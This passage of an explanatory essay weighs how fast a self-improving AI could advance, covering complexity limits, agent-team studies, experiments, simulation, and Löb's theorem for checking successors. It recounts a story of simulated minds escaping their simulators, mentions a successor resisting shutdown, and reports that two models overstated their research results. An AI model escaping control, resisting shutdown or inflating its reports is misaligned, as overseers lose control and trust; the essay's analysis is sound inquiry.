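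The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models need no correction. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research speeds up growth but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Trammell thinks the ceiling rarely mattered in the past, when researchers were scarce. Nobody has measured how fast it would rise for AI.

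A team of AI copies would have some advantages over a human research team of the same size. A new copy starts with everything the original knows, and copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. But today's copies also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein. The machine could reduce this duplication by making its minds differ, but it would have to learn which differences help.

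### How far does brute force go?

Even with vast computing power, the machine could not skip the thinking and try everything. Trammell illustrates this with AI design. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each limited to two values, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. With present-day storage, a structure big enough to hold them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

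How much extra computing helps depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a trillion times as much computing adds only about 40 to n, because 2^40 is about a trillion. A machine that could handle 100 items could then handle 140. If the number of steps grows as n^7, as it does for one standard high-accuracy method of calculating the energy of molecules, the same increase allows a problem about 50 times larger. If it grows as n², the problem can be a million times larger.

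The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses this kind of arithmetic against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. His main example is chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is an n² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor about 41 per cent more intelligent than itself. The successor's own design would be a 19 per cent improvement, the next 9 per cent, and so on. Together, the gains would only double the first AI's intelligence.

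It is fair to infer a slowdown from the assumption, but not a ceiling. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of work, and a machine of intelligence I does I units a day. Going from 100 to 101 takes 201 units, or about two days. Going from 1,000 to 1,001 takes 2,001 units, but the smarter machine also finishes in about two days. Intelligence therefore rises in a straight line, without exploding or levelling off. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machine design with chess, where exponential improvements in the input might bring only linear improvements in performance. If machine design works the same way, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than a straight line.

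There is some evidence for returns of this kind. According to a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Linear gains in chess ratings are larger than they sound, though, because the rating scale is logarithmic.

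The writer Gwern raises several objections to the complexity argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to solve the worst cases exactly, but practical work seldom involves the worst cases or needs exact answers. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the computation needed can grow explosively as cities are added. Yet solvers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. Protein folding is one of Naam's own examples, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins without exactly simulating their atoms.

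Gwern also argues that a small advantage can be enough. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2882, and the best program of 2016 was rated about 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game against him. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. An AI could likewise win a long competition by being slightly better at each step.

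Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity must keep AI weak, but it does less to show that self-improvement would be fast. A small advantage can be enough to win every match without making the next advantage any quicker to find. Nobody knows whether designing better minds is a problem with good approximate solutions, like route planning. Gwern's argument about resources is stronger. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing, but an AI could obtain more, and a machine with nanotechnology could make its own.

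Naam also cites Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Its chips have improved exponentially, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that a large organisation can improve its own tools without causing an explosion, but weaker evidence about AI, because Intel's engineers did not multiply or think faster with each new chip.

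### When do more agents help?

Researchers have recently begun testing teams of AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions using tools such as a web browser. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system joined their results. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or did both. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and test, giving each team the same tools and total computing as a single agent.

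| Task | Worst team, compared with one agent | Best team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other material separately. The planning task had little work to divide. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although only the third job was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

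Checking limited the damage from mistakes. By an estimate based on the agents' transcripts, coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in teams of separate agents and by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure extra work. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, depending on the kind of team.

The study shows when splitting a budget is worthwhile, because every team had to divide a fixed amount of computing. The imagined machine could give each new mind a full budget, so it would avoid part of the penalty of splitting one. Other studies suggest that the machine would still meet diminishing returns. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance first rose and then fell as a team grew, while the amount of text the agents produced rose with the square of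 their number. On logic problems, the accuracy of one 2024 model fell by 27 per cent as the team grew from one agent to eight. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for agents that serve users, the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a team.

Shared mistakes are one reason for the diminishing returns. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. In some teams that number keeps rising as agents join, and in others it has a fixed limit. A standard statistical formula shows how such a limit can arise. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the answers of N agents is as accurate as averaging N / (1 + 0.1(N − 1)) independent answers. Ten agents are then equivalent to about five independent ones,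 and a million agents to about ten.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a much larger team of about 10,000 agents proved a major result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents worked at the same time and found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first ones started. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

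If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The agents worked partly in parallel and partly in sequence. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It encouraged the groups to try varied approaches, then used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to the larger Navier–Stokes effort and gave them that solution, which they used in their work.

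This success shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one hard problem without interfering with each other too much. How much the number mattered is unclear, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, and it switched to a better version of its model during the work. A team of 1,000 might have needed 90 hours or 900. Trammell has proposed studying the effect of group size by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same time, and finding the point where new agents mostly duplicate the work of others.

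The 88 hours also leave out earlier human work. Scientific American traces a key idea to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year developing it with AI help, and progress was slow until August, when they solved a version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI started its project after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and even a rumour that a problem has been solved helps others decide where to put their effort. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, although it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

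Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. A proof needs no laboratory, one correct proof is enough however many attempts fail, and Lean can reject false steps easily. Research on a new AI model has no equivalent of Lean. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and researchers often have to train the large one to find out. Even in the Navier–Stokes project, the Lean work took 17 of the 105 hours. If the agents had found the proof instantly, the project would still have taken those 17 hours, making it only about six times faster.

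### What would a vastly parallel mind do best?

The machine would gain most on work where it can make many independent attempts and check each one easily. Besides proofs, this includes making a program faster while keeping its output the same, or finding a circuit layout that scores well in a reliable simulator. Making many attempts can compensate for very poor odds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and three million have a 95 per cent chance. Making many attempts also helps when nobody knows which approach will work. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a research programme can use more resources when it has several candidate approaches to try at once, and fewer when it has to solve its problems in order.

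Training a large AI model would gain less from parallel work, because each round of adjustments starts from the result of the one before. More computers can run more training experiments at the same time, but they cannot shorten each one indefinitely.

Faster minds would help with this kind of work. In the example with 1 per cent serial work, a million ordinary workers finish almost 100 times sooner than one. If each of them also thinks 1,000 times faster, and the serial part is all thinking, they finish almost 100,000 times sooner.

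Better minds could shorten the chain of sequential steps. Adding up a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 steps, but a million workers could add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. A superintelligence might find many rearrangements like this in its own research, or choose the right approach early and avoid long dead ends. If part of the work is inherently serial and the machine needs an exact answer, it would need faster processors to speed that part up.

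## How much must it learn from experiments rather than thought?

Faster processors would not shorten an experiment such as growing a crystal. If a new generation of machine depends on m experiments in a row, each lasting d days, that generation will take at least m × d days. The machine could reduce m by thinking better and d by using better equipment.

A fast mind would have a strong reason to reduce both. If it thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, it does as much thinking in each day of an experiment as a person does in 27 years.

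### How much can a mind learn from very little data?

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the case for thought through a story in which people with an average IQ of 140 stand for an AI, and slow, rather dim aliens stand for us. The people notice stars changing brightness once a second, in a pattern that looks like a binary code. They receive 4,194,304 bits (half a megabyte) in about six weeks, then nothing for ten years. In that time they work out that the bits may be a picture of a five-dimensional world. The second picture shows objects moving, and by the third they have a decent theory of that world's physics. Much later they learn that they live in a simulation run by the aliens, and they break out of it. By the aliens' clock, the escape takes three days from the start of the people's first conversation with them.

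Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be seriously considering Einstein's.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. This limit is generous, because 100 perfectly informative bits could pick out one theory from 10^30 equally likely ones, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

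But most of those bits are not informative. A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the 21st frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 20. The important evidence may also be too faint for the camera to record. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that, even with nothing else acting on them, each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's was even harder to get. It included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers found only after long and careful observation.

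Yudkowsky's claim is about which theories a mind would think of, while titotal's is about which ones it could establish. An engineer needs established theories, because a chip design depends on how the material behaves. But the machine in the thought experiment would start with the whole record of human science, rather than three frames of video, and titotal expects an AI with the same experimental results to work out the laws of physics far faster than people did. The disagreement that matters for speed is over how much of what the machine needs to know can be inferred from that record.

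### What more intelligence cannot supply

The best-known list of what would hold back a very capable AI comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats intelligence as one ingredient of progress among several. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei names five things that could run short or get in the way:

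- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and chemical processes take their own time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
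- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials, laws and people's habits all slow down change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Even with these limits, Amodei expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly set the pace. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the warning that an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed may have to wait for the physical world.

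Readers who discussed Amodei's essay online thought it made the obstacles seem too permanent. One doubted that anyone could confidently rule out a way round them, because AI might put many times more thought into a problem than civilisation has put into anything so far. Another pointed out that nanotechnology would speed up experiments. Amodei was describing the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the essay is weak evidence about a machine that already has nanotechnology.

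*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees that even a civilisation of brilliant minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but lists ways to wait less. A clever enough mind may find the answer in old data, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests side by side, or combine several tests and separate the results. It can build better equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug the mind wants to try. It can also skip the test by designing a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

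A standard puzzle shows how much time combined tests can save. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals is a good catalyst, and each test takes a day. Testing them one at a time could take almost three years. Testing half the remaining candidates together each day would take ten days. It is faster still to number the chemicals in binary, using ten digits each, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests run on the same day, and the pattern of successes and failures gives the catalyst's number. This works only if the chemicals don't interfere with each other, which the machine would also have to know.

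The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was due to take 15 years and finished two years early. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods and machines. This is good evidence that people can find and remove a bottleneck in the middle of a project, but the fast final stretch came only after a decade of slower work.

### Can a sealed mind learn anything new?

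A theorem about information seems to show that thought alone can achieve almost nothing. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because any program that prints them has to contain more or less all of them.

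Now suppose that a program runs with no input from outside and no source of randomness. Anyone can recreate its state after t steps from two things, the original program and the number t. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so:

complexity after t steps ≤ complexity at the start + about log₂ t

A machine that took 10^30 steps a second for a billion years would gain about 155 bits of information, roughly as much as 19 letters of text hold. An ordinary webcam sends more raw data than that in a thousandth of a second.

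Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, applied this reasoning to self-improving programs in 2008. According to Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), Mahoney counted rewrites instead of steps. The nth version of the program can contain only about log n bits more than the first, so a billion rewrites would add about 30 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

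The theorem is correct, but it applies only to a program that gets no outside information. In a mailing-list exchange called *A model of RSI*, Mahoney said he wanted the term "recursive self-improvement" to cover only systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start. He did not count machine learning or human education. The machine in the thought experiment has sensors and can run experiments, so the limit would not apply to it.

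Even for a sealed machine, complexity is a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) points out that adding random bits to a mind would raise its complexity without making it more intelligent. A program of a few hundred bits might also simulate a universe in which civilisations arise, and those civilisations would add almost nothing to the program's complexity. The measure also ignores running time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* notes that a program can improve itself by finding a faster program that does the same job.

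AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and without any human games. The rules and the learning method fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained player contains little more information than the untrained one. Yet it became far better at chess than any person. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move. Self-play let AlphaZero find good moves in the time available.

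*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. An observer with a fixed amount of computing power describes some data as briefly as possible, using a model of the data plus whatever the model fails to predict. The length of the model in the shortest description is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure this observer can learn. The rest looks random to that observer, even if someone with more computing power could predict it.

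They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule, the pattern was so regular that the models soon had nothing more to learn. Under another, the models made no progress. Under the third, they kept improving as they used more computing, because the rule produced a mixture of randomness and learnable structure. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, so the same amount of computing can create a great deal of learnable structure or none, depending on the rule.

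This explains how a machine sealed off from the world could make large advances in mathematics, games and software, where it knows the rules. But it could not discover which rules apply in the world outside. AlphaZero, for example, was given the rules of chess, and it would have become just as good at a version that nobody plays.

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most useful skills are like this. He says that for most tasks, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task, which is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Learning more efficiently would not help if the relevant data does not exist. Simulating the data would not help either, because some of it depends on choices that people have not made yet. An AI improving itself in a sealed data centre would therefore get better at its own tests but at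 little else.

Reed's examples include running a large company, designing drones for a war and winning an election. These are good reasons to doubt that a sealed AI would become good at everything, but a machine that only needs faster chips and better algorithms can practise on those directly. Reed's more relevant point is that a machine must test learning methods on a wide range of real problems to choose the best general one. A machine that could build and operate equipment would have a supply of such problems, arriving as fast as the equipment worked.

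### What chaos rules out

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every τ days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays within an acceptable error E for:

forecast time = τ × log₂(E/e)

Making the first measurement 1,000 times more precise reduces e by a factor of 1,000. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, the error can then double only about ten more times before it ruins the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, the extra precision extends the forecast by 20 days. A million-fold improvement adds 40 days and a billion-fold improvement adds 60. In reality the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster.

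More intelligence does not change this formula. A perfect model of the atmosphere would remove modeling errors, but measurement errors would still grow. How much this matters depends on the doubling time. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so space mission planners can ignore that chaos. For molecules in a liquid, errors double in a tiny fraction of a second, and no one could predict each molecule's path for long.

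Engineers seldom need to follow each molecule. They can easily predict the pressure in a boiler, even though nobody can say where one molecule of steam will be in a minute. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer of a chaotic system can likewise learn how often each kind of state occurs without being able to predict the next one. Designers can also avoid chaos. A digital circuit pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small errors die out instead of growing. Chaos would limit what the machine could predict about weather, economies and perhaps people, but it would do much less to limit how quickly the machine could design a better computer.

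### How far can simulation replace the laboratory?

Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, so a machine could in principle calculate how a new material would behave instead of making it. Exact calculations take too much computation for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations and do experiments to find out when the approximations fail.

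AI has made the approximations much faster. *The Open Molecules 2025 Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of more than 100 million quantum calculations on molecules and clusters of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours. An AI model trained on such results can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster, so a calculation that took a day takes about nine seconds. But the model also reproduces the errors of the approximation it learned from.

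AI can also propose materials with specified properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used their system MatterGen to propose materials with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals. Researchers made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals. Its structure was roughly as predicted, except that some of the tantalum and chromium atoms were in each other's places. An error of about 15 per cent is good for a first attempt at a new material, but it would be far too large for a machine part that has to fit its neighbours to within the width of an atom.

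The computer found the candidate quickly, and people then had to make and measure it. Simulation mostly helps in this way, by reducing the number of experiments needed. It is weakest where the outcome depends on impurities, defects and surfaces that it leaves out, or where nobody knows how to make the material. Biology is even harder. Biologists do not know what hundreds of genes do even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, according to Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*.

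A machine with far better computers could replace rough approximations with accurate calculations. The gain would be modest for the most demanding methods, because the computation they require rises so steeply with the size of the molecule. Atom-by-atom construction would also make simulation easier. Engineers struggle to simulate ordinary steel because every piece has a different arrangement of grains and flaws. If the machine could place every atom as designed, the object it built would match the one it had simulated, and one careful measurement would hold for every copy.

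### Which experiments would nanotechnology shorten?

Small experiments are often fast. The time a molecule takes to drift across a container rises with the square of the distance, so a container 1,000 times narrower mixes a million times faster. Small experiments also need little space. A cubic centimetre could hold a trillion test chambers, each a micron across, if walls and instruments took up no room, so the real number would be lower.

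The table shows how much this would help with different kinds of question. The figures are illustrative and assume that the equipment works.

| Question | What sets the wait | With tiny, numerous experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Do two dissolved chemicals react quickly? | about 8 minutes to drift a millimetre through water | half a millisecond to drift a micron |
| Which of a million designs works best? | how many the laboratory can test at once | one round of tests |
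| Does a part fail at random once in a billion years of use? | total hours of use | a trillion parts give 2.7 billion years of use in a day |
| Does a part wear out after 100 billion movements? | movements per second | 28 hours at a million movements a second |
| Does a material decay after ten years? | the chemistry of decay | ten years, or less if heat speeds up the same decay |
| How does a mouse age? | the animal's biology | still two or three years |
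| Does a training method work at full size? | a long chain of calculations | no change without faster computers |

Testing more parts at once helps find random failures, but not failures caused by ageing. A trillion parts running for one day add up to billions of years of use, yet none is more than a day old, so the test will miss a weakness that appears in the tenth year, even if every part has it.

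Engineers get round this by heating things. For many kinds of chemical decay, raising the temperature from T₁ to T₂ multiplies the speed by:

exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Eₐ is the energy barrier the reaction must cross, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronic parts, going from 55 °C to 125 °C speeds up the decay about 78 times, so ten years of ageing takes 47 days. More heat would shorten the test further, but it might also melt something or start a reaction that never happens in normal use, and the test would then no longer measure normal ageing.

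A self-improving machine might not need to know how its parts behave after ten years. If it replaces its hardware every week, a part only has to last a week, and a week's test is enough. Slow ageing matters for things it wants to keep, such as its long-term memory or a power station. Similarly, the speed of biological growth would limit the machine only if it needed biology. It might at first, because the route to nanotechnology that Yudkowsky and Soares describe starts in a biology laboratory. The machine would have to develop the first working assemblers with ordinary equipment, without nanotechnology to speed up its experiments.

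Training runs are the experiments most directly connected to self-improvement. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptic's argument that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take computing. It concludes that there is a good chance the need for computing would not slow a software explosion until late on, partly because thought can replace computing more easily in AI research than labour can replace capital in the rest of the economy.

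A training run is an experiment that happens entirely inside a computer, so a machine that can rebuild its hardware could speed it up. A 100-day run would take about nine seconds on a computer that did every step a million times faster, though the machine might then choose runs with many more steps. The physics of computing limits how short these experiments can get. The length of a physical experiment depends on the thing being tested, whether that is a material or a mouse, which ages no faster in a better laboratory.

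### How well do current systems learn from experiments?

Two studies from 2026 gave AI systems research questions that they could answer only by running experiments on other AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method, so they could not recall it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

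Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from research not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The models in both studies could run experiments, so a lack of experiments does not explain their failure. They seem to have been worse than people at deciding what to try and at judging the results. If so, better thinking would currently speed up AI research a great deal, even without more experiments. But the studies are small, and they cannot show how few experiments a superintelligence would need.

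Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that bears more directly on Yudkowsky's claim. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Riemann's geometry, special relativity and the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit were all known by 1911.

Einstein's work suggests that the data were sufficient. In 1911 his prediction of how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight was about half the correct amount. He had corrected the figure by 1915 through further reasoning, and the finished theory also accounted for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers first measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. As Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement, a careful physicist did not have to wait for the eclipse to see that the theory was probably right.

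An AI that passed the test would show that a machine can find a deep theory in existing records without new experiments, but not that three frames of an apple are enough, because the training data would include centuries of astronomy. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the AI might have had too little to read. The writings that survive from before 1911 are a small fraction of what a modern model learns from.

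General relativity is also a case that favours thought over experiment. It has few adjustable parts, and one old anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, was enough to support it. The strength of a new alloy or the best way to train a large network depends on many details, and the records of 1911 contain no comparable evidence about either.

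## Would checking each successor slow it down?

A self-improving machine would also need to check that its successor works and will pursue the same goals. A successor that doesn't work wastes one cycle, but a capable successor with different goals could do permanent damage, because it might resist any attempt to switch it off. Checking adds to the generation time. If the machine designs a successor in an hour and then checks it for a week, designing faster would save almost no time.

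The machine cannot check a successor by working out everything the successor will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a machine able to do this would already be as clever as its successor. This is called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The machine has to judge its successor in general terms instead, as a chess fan can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

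Some of a successor's abilities are easy to check. A machine that cannot factor a huge number can still check its successor's answer by multiplying the factors together. Overall intelligence is harder to judge. Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level, and that a change may improve one skill while damaging another. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can work out how every possible program will behave. The machine could avoid this problem by considering only designs that it knows how to check, although it might miss some better ones.

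### Löb's theorem

A proof can cover cases that nobody has looked at individually. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order without trying every list. Suppose, then, that a machine acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. To approve the successor, the machine might reason like this:

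1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The machine cannot prove the second step. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that for any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

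In words, T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. If T proved L, it would also prove □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. Combining □L with the meaning of L would give a proof of φ. T can reproduce this whole argument, so T proves □L → □φ.
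3. Together with the assumption, this gives a proof of □L → φ. But that is what L means, so T proves L.
4. T therefore proves □L too, and from □L → φ it proves φ.

If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that T cannot prove its own consistency unless T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For the machine, φ is "this action is safe". If T could prove the second step for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The machine could avoid the second step by proving each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, but then it would be doing all the successor's thinking. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this problem the Löbian obstacle. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors much like itself, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to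 the next.

The obstacle affects only successors that will rely on proofs of their own. A machine can prove, for example, that a new chip multiplies correctly without proving anything about T. More thinking time would not remove the obstacle where it does apply.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Adding the axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy gives a stronger system, T₁, and repeating the step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. A machine that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out a drawback: each generation can prove less than the one before. The chain also ends after 100 generations. A machine could start with a billion levels and probably never run out, but it still could not approve a successor with a system as strong as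 its own.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the chain forever without the power of proof falling below a chosen level, though neither is a realistic way for a machine to think. In one, the axioms include a number k, whose value the machine cannot work out. The machine can prove that its successor is safe for k − 1 more steps if k is above zero, and someone outside the system can see that k could be as large as anyone likes. The other method has the odd side effect of letting the machine prove that a standard theory of mathematics contains a contradiction.

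Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), replaces provability with a related idea, "assertibility", which lets a system affirm its own soundness in a limited sense. He also mentions a more practical option, in which the successor cannot act and only helps to find proofs. The old machine would check them with its own small, trusted proof checker. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, so this might add little delay. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

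Too much trust in successors can also cause delay. In the procrastination paradox, which Yampolskiy includes among the obstacles to self-improvement, a machine sees no difference between making a change now and leaving it to a later version. The later version reasons the same way, so the change never happens. The paradox depends on the machine losing nothing by waiting, since a loss from each day's delay would give it a reason to act.

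### Does a real machine need proof?

In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) concede that real machines are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available formal model of how a machine could reason about a smarter one. Hibbard argues that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because both start from assumptions about which worlds are likely. Nivel and Thórisson insist that experiment is the only practical way for a program to rewrite itself, according to Yampolskiy (2015) in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

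A machine that reasons with probabilities can accept a small chance that its successor is wrong. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such a machine. It also sketches conditions under which machines that maximise expected benefit would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Soares and Fallenstein were less optimistic in 2014, because many similar obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses one such logic and warns that it does not resolve the problem, since it still needs a version that a computer can run and a demonstration with a self-modifying agent.

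These difficulties arise in finding a complete theory of self-trust, but people manage without one. Engineers replace their tools and train their successors without proving that their own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem therefore limits one design for a self-improving machine, and a machine with a different design could still improve quickly.

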